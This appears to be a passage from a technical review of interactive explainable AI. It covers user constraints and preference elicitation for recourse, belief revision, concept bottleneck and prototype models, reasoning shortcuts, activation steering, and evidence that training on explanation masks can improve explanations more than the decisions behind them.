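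Constraints can come from domain experts as well as users. *GeCo* (2021) describes an earlier interactive system in which a domain expert supplies the constraints. *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (2022) combines general constraints from experts with personal ones from users. In its user studies, people ranked counterfactuals that respected both kinds above those that respected only the experts' constraints.

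### Learning what a change costs the user

A constraint can rule out a change, but it doesn't specify how hard the permitted changes are for the user. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that advises an applicant to cut monthly expenses when those expenses are high because of an illness that doesn't appear in the bank's records. People can rarely put a number on how hard a change would be, so the paper's system, PEAR, shows the user two to four plans at a time and asks which one they prefer.

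The cost of changing feature k from s to s′ is

wₖ·|s′ₖ − sₖ| + Σ wⱼₖ·sⱼ

The first part grows with the size of the change. The second part accounts for related features that make the change easier or harder. For example, a manager can get a raise more easily than a junior employee. The order of the steps in a plan therefore matters, since earning a degree first may make a raise easier to get.

PEAR starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights w, and updates it after each choice. Because people sometimes pick a plan that is not the best for them, PEAR models the probability of choosing plan I as proportional to exp(−λ·C(I)), where C(I) is the plan's cost and a larger λ means fewer mistakes.

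Suppose that cutting expenses has a cost of 1 for 90% of applicants and 4 for the other 10%, that taking a smaller loan has a cost of 2 for everyone, and that λ is 1. Applicants in the first group then choose the smaller loan 27% of the time, and those in the second group choose it 88% of the time. The table shows what the system infers about an applicant who keeps choosing the smaller loan.

| Times chosen | Probability that cutting expenses is hard | Expected cost of cutting expenses |
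|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 54% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 80% | 3.4 |

After one answer, the system still recommends cutting expenses. After two, the expected cost is above 2 and it recommends the smaller loan.

De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on simulated users. The initial, impersonal plan had a higher cost for the user than the ideal plan, and asking ten questions removed between 55% and 91% of the difference. Results were best when each question offered four options and users made no mistakes. On census data, PEAR found a plan for almost everyone, at an average cost of 147, compared with 286 for the impersonal method it extends. Another impersonal method averaged 154 but found plans for only 78% of people.

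Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, object that a system that learns only costs may still suggest changes the user cannot make. Before showing any recommendation, they ask users to mark impossible changes and rank or rate the others, and they use the answers as a personal prior. In their experiments, ruling out changes could make recommendations considerably less realistic and less likely to reverse the decision. Adding preferences had a smaller negative effect, but recommendations could still include the least preferred changes. Including personal limits also revealed differences between social groups in how costly and realistic the recommendations were, which a standard cost for everyone would hide.

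There is little evidence on how real users respond to being questioned in this way. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) tested two interfaces with 12 people playing loan applicants. One interface learned from their ratings, and the other let them change any available feature. Some participants found the second more exciting but slower or more confusing. None of the differences in ratings between the interfaces were statistically significant.

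### When statements conflict

A user's statement may contradict the model, the explanation or something the user said earlier. ReasonX returns "No answer" both when a constraint contradicts the model and when two constraints contradict each other, and the user has to work out which constraint to withdraw. Fragkathoulas and Pitoura avoid some contradictions by allowing only one constraint per feature at a time.

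Rago and Martinez (2024) propose a more general treatment in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*. Belief-change theory studies how a set of beliefs should change when new information contradicts it. Here the beliefs form a knowledge base of recorded cases, with the model's classifications, and general rules that explain those classifications. One of their examples has three yes-or-no features and three classes, here called A, B and C.

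| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Model's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A |
| No | Yes | Yes | B |
| Yes | No | Yes | B |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A |
| Yes | No | No | C |
| No | Yes | No | A |

Two explanations fit all six cases: "if features 1 and 2 are present, the class is A" and "if feature 2 or 3 is present, the class is not C". A user now states that a case with all three features belongs to class B. This contradicts the fourth case and the first explanation. Rago and Martinez let the response depend on how much the system should trust the user:

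- When a developer is debugging the model, the feedback takes priority. The system changes the recorded class to B and corrects the explanation.
- When a small group is evaluating the model, the feedback and the existing knowledge count about equally, and the system may modify either.
- When the model is in wide use, existing knowledge takes priority, and the system accepts at most the part of the feedback that fits it.

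In this example, partial acceptance would achieve nothing. The system could weaken "B" to "A or B", but the recorded case already implies that.

The theory states its requirements as postulates, which restrict the result of a revision without saying how to compute it:

- Success: the revised knowledge base includes the feedback.
- Inclusion: the revision adds nothing except the feedback.
- Consistency: no two rules give the same case incompatible classes.
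- Relevance: the revision removes a rule only if the rule contributes to a conflict.
- Uniformity: if two pieces of feedback conflict with the existing knowledge in exactly the same way, the same existing rules survive.

Rago and Martinez consider relevance and uniformity suitable in all three settings. They would require success only during development, and would relax consistency so that feedback need not repair existing contradictions. Inclusion is more problematic because it can rule out sensible revisions. Suppose the user states that a case with only feature 3 belongs to class C. No recorded case has this combination, but the second explanation excludes C. The system could sensibly narrow that explanation to cases with feature 2 or with both features 1 and 3, which would still cover every recorded case it covered before. Inclusion forbids this because the narrower rule is new, so the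 system would have to delete the whole explanation. Rago and Martinez therefore suggest versions of inclusion that let a system narrow rules, but they leave the procedures for such revisions to future work.

Relevance keeps changes small, but people may change more when they revise their own beliefs. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people everyday statements, a fact that contradicted them and an explanation of the contradiction. Participants changed more statements than necessary in 67% of the answers that could be classified. In the simplest problems, where one change was enough, they made 2.14 on average. Two other experiments found rates of 83% and 86%, but these are weaker evidence because they counted changing a general rule instead of a single fact as more than minimal, although classical theory allows either. If users of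 explanations behave the same way, a system that follows relevance may keep rules that its user has already given up.

### What the user controls

Constraints and preferences let the user choose which true statements about the model to see, provided that any surrogate is accurate. For a patient with both the opacity and the hospital tag, a radiologist can ask what would remove the pneumonia flag if the tag stayed the same, then hold the opacity fixed instead. The second answer is that the tag would have to be absent, which exposes the shortcut. A fixed prior like KICE's would favour the answer about the opacity every time. The second query also tests whether a repaired model ignores the tag, because it would then have no answer. State and colleagues similarly use constraints to look for decisions that depend on age, race or sex.

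The radiologist still cannot repair the model this way, and it continues to miss pneumonia in patients without the tag until someone retrains it.

Feedback about the correct class can also make the explanation false. If the radiologist states that every patient with an opacity has pneumonia, and the system gives this statement priority, the knowledge base will contain a rule that the model does not follow. Rago and Martinez acknowledge that the knowledge base can diverge from the model, and suggest using the distance between them as a sign that the model needs retraining. They also prove that if the recorded cases are complete and match the model, any rule consistent with those cases agrees with the model on them. That guarantee would not help with the pneumonia model, because the radiologist's rule already agrees with the model on every training patient.

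## Priors and corrections expressed in named concepts

Highlighted pixels show which part of an image a model relies on, but not which property of that part. In an example from Teso and colleagues, the highlighted pixels cover a red sports car, and the prediction may depend on the car or only on its colour. A user's pixel mask likewise can't specify which property is irrelevant.

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, demonstrate the problem on ColorMNIST, a dataset of coloured digits. A network reached 100% accuracy in training but only 23% in testing, where the colours no longer matched the digits. It classified one zero, which had the colour of the training nines, as a nine. Grad-CAM highlighted the zero itself, which is the region a user would want the network to use. Masking the digit to stop the network from using its colour would also have stopped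 it from using its shape.

The hospital tag in the pneumonia example is easy to mask because it lies outside the lungs. If the shortcut were a darker exposure that one hospital used for all its X-rays, it would also affect every pixel of the opacity. A radiologist would then need a way to mark exposure itself as irrelevant.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write this as f(g(x)), where g turns the input x into concept values and f turns those values into a label. Developers choose the concepts and need training data annotated with them, so the list of concepts is a prior. When the model is in use, a person can replace a concept value that looks wrong, and f recomputes the answer. This form of feedback is what Koh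 and colleagues call an intervention.

Suppose a pneumonia model has two concepts, opacity and fluid around the lungs. Its score is 0.7·opacity + 0.3·fluid, and it flags pneumonia above 0.5. For one patient, g gives an opacity value of 0.4 and a fluid value of 0.6, so the score is 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46 and the model does not flag the patient. A radiologist who sees a clear opacity sets that value to 1. The score rises to 0.88 and the model flags the patient. If she also sets fluid to 0, the score falls to 0.7, which is still above the threshold. Neither correction changes g or f, so the model will make the same mistake on the next similar patient.

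Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits f to the annotated concept values. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to the values g produces. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. The tasks were grading arthritis from knee X-rays using 10 concepts, such as bone spurs, and identifying 200 bird species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

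| Training | Arthritis error (root mean square, grades 0 to 3) | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it did on the birds.

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concept values with annotated ones. Correcting two concepts lowered the arthritis error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all 10 corrected, the independent model did best, as one would expect, because its f had learned from annotated values. Corrections also helped with the birds, but the researchers call those results optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species have the same concept values.

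Concepts can also protect against some shortcuts. In another test, each bird species had its own type of background in training and a different one in testing. The standard model's error was 63%, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training, and g is less likely to rely on any of them.

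The pneumonia data would not give this protection, because the opacity and the tag always agree in it. A g that detects only the tag would get every training value of "opacity" right. Koh and colleagues warn that concept accuracy on a skewed validation set can be high despite such errors. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports evidence of a similar fault. Post-hoc explanations of trained bottleneck models showed that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

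*Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of intervention. A user can correct a predicted concept value or edit the input so that the concept appears or disappears. Editing the input is the better test of g. If someone removed the opacity from an X-ray and the "opacity" value stayed high, the radiologist would know that g was responding to something else. The paper also limits how many concepts a user may correct, since each correction takes effort.

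*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck, and a text classifier predicts the label from it. The researchers took test images from the 20 classes with the most errors and added one concept to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on a set of flower photos. However, they chose each concept from the image's true class, which a user who doesn't know the answer could not do. The gain is therefore better evidence that the classifier responds to concepts than of what users could achieve.

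### Correcting how a model uses concepts

Interventions correct one case at a time, so users who want to correct the model itself need to give feedback that changes its training. Teso and colleagues point out that a concept-based model can fail because its concepts are wrong or because it combines good concepts badly.

Stammer and colleagues worked on the second fault. In their model, one network divides an image into objects and records each object's shape, size, material, colour and position in a table. Another network classifies the image from this table. An attribution method scores every entry in the table, so an explanation can show that the model relied on the colour of the large cube. The user gives feedback as a mask over the table, and training penalises explanations that disagree with the mask. A mask can apply to one image, one class or the whole dataset.

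They tested this on CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of artificial scenes of simple objects with built-in shortcuts. In the three-class version, the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in training but can be any colour in testing. The second class contains a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal in training. The third class has no shortcut. The table shows accuracy on test images without the shortcuts. Every model scored at least 96% on images that still had them.

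| Model and feedback | Three classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, no feedback | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Image network, masks showing the relevant objects | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Concept model, no feedback | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Concept model, feedback on the table | 91.3% | 95.0% |

The pixel masks barely helped in the three-class version. They directed the image network to the right cube but could not rule out the cube's colour as a basis for classification. The setup gave the concept model an advantage, though. Its object network had already learned the attributes from annotated scenes, and the simulated user supplied the true rule for each class, which is much more information than a typical correction contains.

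A single rule that grey should never matter is closer to what a real user might say. It raised accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Because the classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The rule mostly moved errors from the first class to the other two, though Stammer and colleagues describe its overall effect as a minor advantage.

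### Feedback on the concepts themselves

Some models learn their own concepts instead of starting from a list. A part-prototype network stores small pieces of training images, such as a bird's head, as prototypes and classifies a new image by how closely its parts resemble them. A shortcut, such as a patch of sky, can then show up as a prototype.

Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, let users correct such a network with a few clicks. Their method, ProtoPDebug, shows each prototype along with the training images that activate it most. The user can mark the highlighted part as something to forget or something to keep. The system cuts that part out of the image, stores it and retrains the network with the loss

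ordinary loss + λf · forgetting + λr · remembering

The forgetting term is calculated by taking the strongest response to a forbidden part among each class's prototypes, then averaging over the classes. The remembering term lowers the loss when prototypes stay close to the approved parts. A prototype's response falls as its distance d from a part grows, for example as exp(−d²). With this formula, a prototype identical to a forbidden patch of sky would have a response of 1, and one at a distance of 2 would have a response of about 0.02. The stored parts stay in the loss during later rounds, which makes the network less likely to learn the same shortcut again.

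In one test, the training photos of three of five bird species contained coloured squares. With one corrective click per square, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained on clean photos. An earlier method, which penalises prototypes for responding to masked pixels, did not improve with three masks and still did worse than ProtoPDebug with a mask for every training image. One click can replace many masks because a coloured square is irrelevant in every photo that contains it.

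Natural backgrounds were harder to correct for. After user feedback removed tree branches from one species' prototypes, the network began to rely on a chain in the photos, which needed another correction. Over the whole process, the average F1 score on five species rose from 0.56 to 0.62. In detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays, with test images from different sources than the training images, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is a large improvement but still poor for a diagnostic model.

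A prototype can also be hard to correct because it mixes two things, such as a bird's head and its wing. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for users to split such prototypes. The user sorts the prototype's image patches into two groups, and the system trains a copy of the prototype on each group. In a study with 54 people, participants judged 80% to 88% of the split prototypes more consistent than before, and the task took six to ten minutes. When ten prototypes were split automatically, accuracy on real bird photos stayed at 84.3%, but accuracy on artificial birds fell as the number of splits grew. The participants saw only the ten prototypes that looked most mixed and rated the results of their own sorting, so the study provides little evidence about typical prototypes.

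Teso and colleagues describe a method by Lage and Doshi-Velez that involves the user while the model is still learning its concepts. An expert answers questions about links between inputs and concepts, such as whether the drug lorazepam contributes to the concept "depression". The system selects the questions whose answers would be most informative and adds the answers to the training loss. For a pneumonia model, the expert could answer that the hospital tag does not contribute to "opacity", which would stop the model from learning the tag as a shortcut for that concept. Bontempelli and colleagues agree that this approach can prevent shortcuts but note that it needs domain experts and a model whose workings can be inspected.

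### Concept leakage

Leakage occurs when concept values carry information that their names do not suggest. Suppose the tag helps predict the label even among patients who have an opacity. A jointly trained model could give these patients an "opacity" value of 0.9 when the tag is present and 0.7 when it is not, and f could flag only patients with values above 0.8. Both values correctly indicate an opacity, so concept accuracy would be perfect. But f would not flag a patient with an opacity and no tag, and the radiologist would see no wrong concept to correct.

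Koh and colleagues found a related problem in a joint model trained with a low λ of 0.01, which gave the label much more weight than the concepts. Replacing the model's predicted concept values with the annotated ones slightly increased the arthritis error. Correcting such a model can make its predictions worse because f has learned to use values that represent something other than the named concepts.

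Independent training gives some protection against leakage, since f learns only from annotated values and cannot learn a hidden code. In the bird results, however, its error was 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training. It also needs many annotations. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, note that bottleneck models remain prone to leakage when concept annotations are scarce.

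### Reasoning shortcuts

Neurosymbolic models combine a neural network that recognises concepts with rules that derive the label from those concepts. The rules are a prior, and training often uses labels but no concept annotations. *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) studies reasoning shortcuts, in which a model fits the training labels as well as any model could but assigns the wrong concepts.

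Their main example is a model that takes two handwritten digits as input and is trained only on their sum. Suppose every training pair is either 0 and 6 or 2 and 8. A network that reads both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5, gets every sum right, because 3 + 3 = 6 and 5 + 5 = 10. Given a 6 and an 8, it would output 8 instead of 14. More training on the same pairs cannot correct this, since the loss is already at its minimum.

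Galván-López and colleagues use the sum 10 to show how little information a label can contain. Nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 10, from (1, 9) to (9, 1). A network could predict (8, 2) for every pair and satisfy the addition rule without learning to read digits.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia address this by labelling one image of each concept. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the embedding of the labelled image (or the average of several) becomes that concept's prototype. The probability of a concept is proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance from the new image to the prototype. If the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for 8 and 3 to the prototype for 5, and no others are near, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. Training still has to satisfy the rules, but the model is now more likely to classify an image that looks like an 8 as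 an 8.

The table shows F1 scores for concept recognition with DeepProbLog, one of the neurosymbolic systems tested. The digit and shape tasks used one labelled image per concept, and the driving task used 126 labelled images.

| Training | Digit sums | Patterns of coloured shapes | Reasons for driving decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and labels only | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Pretraining on the labelled images | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
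| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

For the digits and shapes, pretraining also used more than 150 altered copies of the labelled images. Prototypes made a clear difference with the digits, but most of the gain with the shapes came from having labelled images at all. Only the driving task used real scenes, and its score of 0.16 is too low for anyone to rely on the concepts.

Earlier remedies include labelling every image of some concepts, rewarding the network for using a wider range of concepts, and requiring it to reconstruct the image. On the digit task, none of these alone raised concept F1 above 0.55 in any of the three systems tested. Combining the first two worked about as well as prototypes in two systems but reached an F1 of only 0.31 in the third. However, prototypes require an example of nearly every concept. On the shape task, DeepProbLog's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one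 concept had no labelled image, and to 0.42 when two had none.

The 2025 method also needs a loss function designed around each task's rules. Galván-López and colleagues avoid this with Soft-PNet, which keeps a list of the concept assignments that the rules allow, scores each by how well the images match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the highest-scoring ones. For example, images of a 3 and a 7 might be labelled with their sum, 10. If the prototypes give the first image a 60% chance of being a 3 and a 20% chance of being an 8, and the second a 50% chance of being a 7 and a 10% chance of being a 2, then (3, 7) scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and (8, 2) scores 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If these were the only candidates, they would get weights of 94% and 6% at the simplest setting.

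On digit sums, Soft-PNet recognised 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for a similar search without prototypes. The 2025 method reached 85% in the same experiment, but its results varied widely between runs, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for the same combination of techniques. Soft-PNet's advantage over their method is therefore uncertain. On small Sudoku boards and the coloured shapes, the two methods performed about equally well, and Soft-PNet trained faster.

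The Sudoku test also shows that correct labels are weak evidence of correct concepts. The search without prototypes correctly classified 76% of boards as valid or invalid but recognised only 32% of the digits.

One labelled example would not be enough for the pneumonia model. If the rule is "flag if there is an opacity" and the labelled X-ray also has a hospital tag, the prototype will contain both. The example has to show an opacity without the tag, which the model could use as a shortcut.

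### Steering the components of a trained model

Concept bottlenecks and rules require developers to name concepts before training. In *From Attribution to Action: A Human-Centered Application of Activation Steering*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) instead look for concepts inside an already trained model, CLIP, and let users strengthen or weaken them. CLIP classifies images by comparing them with text labels.

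CLIP represents an image x as a long list of numbers, few of which have a clear meaning on their own. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on these lists, rewrites each one as a sum of components that are easier to interpret:

x = Σ aⱼ·vⱼ + b + ε

Here vⱼ is the direction of component j, aⱼ is its activation (how strongly it is present in this image), b is a constant and ε is the part the components do not capture. After training, the system assigns each component a tentative name by finding the images that activate it most and the text labels that best match those images.

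The component's attribution for an output y is

Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

This is its activation times the rate at which the output changes with it. If a component has an activation of 4 and the output rises by 2 for each unit, the attribution is 8. Removing the component would lower a linear output by exactly 8, but a neural network's output is not linear, so users have to test the effect. They do this by choosing a number mⱼ between −1 and 1, which rescales the activation to

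aⱼ′ = aⱼ(1 + mⱼ)

Setting m to −1 removes the component, 0 leaves it unchanged and 1 doubles it. With m = −0.5, an activation of 4 becomes 2. The system then reruns the prediction. Steering does not change the weights, so it corrects one prediction at a time, as an intervention on a concept bottleneck does.

In the web tool SemanticLens, users review a prediction, inspect the components with the highest attributions, form a hypothesis and test it by steering. In one demonstration, placing the word "regular" over a photo of a melanoma made a medical version of CLIP misclassify the photo. The component with the highest attribution responded to text, and removing that component restored the correct diagnosis.

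Labarta and colleagues interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, only one of whom had used steering before. Each session took about 40 minutes and had two tasks. In the first, text in a photo caused a wrong classification. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards one of lower status. Participants worked with attributions alone before they could steer. Labarta's team then coded what the participants said and did.

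| What participants said or did | Number out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Completed a test of what caused the error | 8 |
| Stated a hypothesis before steering | 6 |
| Mentioned limits to their causal conclusions | 5 |
| Based strong trust on plausible explanations, before steering | 2 |
| Based trust on the model's observed responses, after steering | 6 |
| Made their trust depend on further validation | 3 |
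| Suppressed suspicious components | 7 |
| Amplified desired components | 2 |

All eight participants corrected both errors, averaging 2.1 attempts on the first task and 1.5 on the second. One person corrected the text error on the fourth attempt without recognising the problem or finding the component responsible, so a successful correction does not show that the user understood the fault. Only one participant understood how the control rescales activations. The preference for suppression may come partly from the tool, which ranks components by their contribution to the wrong prediction and so draws attention to components to remove.

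The change in trust is encouraging, but steering may not be its only cause. All participants saw the attributions first and had more practice by the time they could steer. Labarta and colleagues also acknowledge that the faults were easy to spot from the photos. One participant asked for a case they could not have worked out on their own.

Seven participants named at least one risk. Three worried that changing one component could affect others, and three that correcting single images might not carry over to new data. Two thought that too much steering could make the model worse overall, and two pointed out that making several changes at once makes it hard to tell which one had an effect. One participant suggested showing a global score next to each correction, so that users could judge whether fixing one image was worth the effects on all the others.

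## Whether training on explanations changes how the model decides

A user who steers a component sees the new prediction immediately. The effect of a penalty on explanations is harder to check, because the loss falls when the model's explanations match a mask more closely, and explanations can change more than decisions do. This applies whether the mask comes from developers or users.

Suppose training changes how the pneumonia score responds to a partly visible tag. The score is still 0.5 higher with the tag than without it, but it now rises only as the tag goes from a quarter to three quarters visible. In the training images the tag is always either fully visible or absent, and the gradient is zero in both cases. The table compares this stepped model with the original and with a repaired one that ignores the tag.

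| Model | Gradient for opacity, training patients | Gradient for tag, training patients | Score with opacity but no tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repaired | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stepped | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three models classify every training patient correctly. Gradient-based explanations attribute the predictions of both the repaired model and the stepped model to the opacity alone, so a penalty on the tag's gradient does not distinguish between them. But the stepped model still misses every pneumonia patient without a tag. Heo and colleagues showed with a curved decision boundary that a real network can do something similar.

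### A test with planted shortcuts

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) built a dataset with known shortcuts to find out how often a model's explanations don't reflect how it decides. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to classify the garment into one of ten classes. The shortcut was a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the type of background photo, or a colour tint over the whole image. It matched the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. Another version of the dataset had no shortcut. The mask was the garment's exact outline.

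The experiments used a convolutional network (ResNet18) trained from scratch and a vision transformer pretrained on a large photo collection. Both were trained with the ordinary loss plus one of four objectives from *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), or all four together.

| Objective | What it asks of the network |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The right answer on a copy that shows only the garment, on a plain background |
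| Uncertainty | Equal probabilities for all classes on a copy with the garment covered |
| Invariance | No attribution outside the garment |
| Alignment | An attribution map that matches the garment's outline |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty change the training data, as CAIPI's counterexamples do, while Invariance and Alignment constrain the explanation. The Invariance loss is the share of attribution outside the mask. The Alignment loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the attribution map and the mask. That similarity is 1 if the two are proportional and 0 if they do not overlap. With a mask that covers the opacity, the original pneumonia model has an Invariance loss of 0.5 and an Alignment loss of 0.29. Both losses are 0 for the repaired and stepped models. Sufficiency distinguishes these two models because it adds a patient with an opacity, no tag and the label "pneumonia", whom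 the stepped model misclassifies.

Dembinsky and colleagues then measured four properties of each network:

- Robustness is accuracy on test images where the shortcut is random.
- Reliance is accuracy on images that show only the garment, minus accuracy on images that show only the shortcut.
- Plausibility is the share of attribution that falls on the garment, measured with six explainers, including LIME and SHAP.
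- Faithfulness is how well the explanation's ranking of pixels predicts what happens when those pixels change.

For faithfulness, they replaced pixels step by step, once starting with those the explanation ranked highest and once with those it ranked lowest. At step i, Mᵢ (highest first) and Lᵢ (lowest first) are 1 if the network still predicts the same class and 0 if it does not. Over n steps, the score is

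Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

A good ranking scores high because replacing important pixels changes the prediction early, while replacing unimportant ones does not. With 20 steps, the first step has a weight of 1 and the tenth a weight of only 0.17.

### What changed and what did not

Networks trained without any of the four objectives used the shortcuts, as intended. Stronger shortcuts raised accuracy on images like those in training and lowered it on images with random shortcuts.

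Sufficiency raised average accuracy on the randomised images by up to 4.8 percentage points and made the networks rely more on the garment. Its gains were clearest for the coloured squares and for backgrounds that matched the garment most of the time. Invariance and Alignment raised average plausibility by up to 14 points but average accuracy by at most 1.6. Uncertainty rarely helped, and when it made a network less able to use the shortcut, it often made the network worse at recognising the garment too. None of the objectives had much effect where there was no shortcut to correct. Results for the transformer were similar, with less room for improvement.

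Using all four objectives together sometimes helped against the squares, but it often greatly reduced accuracy on images that still had the shortcut. Some loss is expected there, since using the shortcut improves accuracy on those images. Dembinsky and colleagues suspect that the objectives also interfere with each other, though they did not tune the four strengths jointly.

Plausibility improved mainly for gradient-based explanations, the kind used in training. It improved less, and less consistently, for LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image. If the networks had stopped using the background, one would expect all six explainers to show it.

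Faithfulness could fall even when accuracy and plausibility improved. With backgrounds that matched the garment 95% of the time, Sufficiency improved accuracy and reliance, but faithfulness fell for all six explainers. With squares that matched 95% of the time, the four objectives together improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues think the explanations shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour did. Before the correction, the explanations could be highly faithful because they pointed to the square, so a high faithfulness score does not mean that a model uses the right evidence.

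They interpret these results through Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. Agreement with a rationale is a proxy for using the right evidence, so training that rewards agreement directly can increase it without a matching change in the evidence the model uses. Concept leakage is a similar problem that involves concept values instead of attributions.

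The network's reliance on tints was harder to correct than its reliance on squares or backgrounds because tints also cover the garment. A copy that shows only a tinted garment still contains the tint, so Sufficiency trains the network on the shortcut along with the shape. Attribution constraints have the same difficulty, since a network that uses the tint in the garment's own pixels puts all its attribution inside the mask and incurs no Invariance loss. Invariance and Alignment did better relative to Sufficiency on tinted images, but mostly because Sufficiency had lost its advantage.

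The reliance measure favours Sufficiency because the measure's garment-only test images have the same plain background as the copies used in training. Accuracy on the randomised images is better evidence because those images keep their backgrounds. But the main results use the strength of each objective that gave the highest accuracy on these same randomised test images, so the gains are probably overstated. A developer without randomised images could not choose the strengths this way.

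The benchmark is also much simpler than a hospital's data. Each dataset has one planted shortcut, and the mask is exact. Real images can contain several shortcuts, and an outline drawn by a person may leave out useful evidence. The experiments used only plain gradients as the explanation in training, so other attribution methods might do better.

### Better decisions without better maps

Earlier evidence from X-rays pointed in this direction. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks on data where disease was correlated with the source of the image, then tested them on data with the correlation reversed. In one task, detecting an enlarged heart, most of the sick patients came from one of two image collections, and a mask marked the edges of the image as irrelevant. In the other, detecting pneumonia,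 most of the sick patients had been X-rayed from the same side (front or back), and boxes marked the relevant areas.

The table shows the AUC on the reversed data and the overlap between the mask and the pixels with the largest gradients, where 1 is a perfect match. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training method | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
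| No mask | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Irrelevant pixels shuffled in training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right-reasons penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

ActDiff makes the network's internal activations similar for an image and for a copy with the irrelevant pixels shuffled. GradMask penalises gradients with respect to the irrelevant pixels. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but did not improve its saliency maps. GradMask had the best maps on that task, but its predictions were no better than guessing. On the heart task, both methods improved the AUC and the maps. Better maps and better predictions are therefore sometimes linked, but neither is a reliable sign of the other.

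Networks with better maps did generalise better in a simpler test with artificial images, where the shortcut was a box in a corner. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the results differed because a filter that a network learns inside the mask can respond to similar patterns outside it, and because a shortcut can also lie inside the mask.

Correction lowered performance on pneumonia data where the direction of the X-ray did not predict disease, so there was nothing to correct. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60 with ActDiff and to 0.50 with shuffled pixels. The main experiments used small datasets and extreme shifts, and the validation data had the same reversed link as the test data, which helped the researchers choose good settings. The results may therefore not apply to milder shifts or to developers who do not know what will change.

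### Gains that do not depend on the mask

When accuracy rises after training with human rationales, the rationales may not be the cause. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. The typical answers in their test set differed from those in the training set, so a model that guessed from the question alone did badly. They trained some models with human maps of the relevant image regions, others with inverted maps that marked the irrelevant regions, and others with random maps.

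| Maps used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |

HINT and SCR train a model to respond more strongly to relevant regions. A model without either scored 40.1%, and random maps produced the full gain over that score. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%, and Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by making the model rely less on typical answers. A penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, applied to just 1% of the training data, reached 48.9% without any maps. On a dataset where the typical answers stayed the same, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

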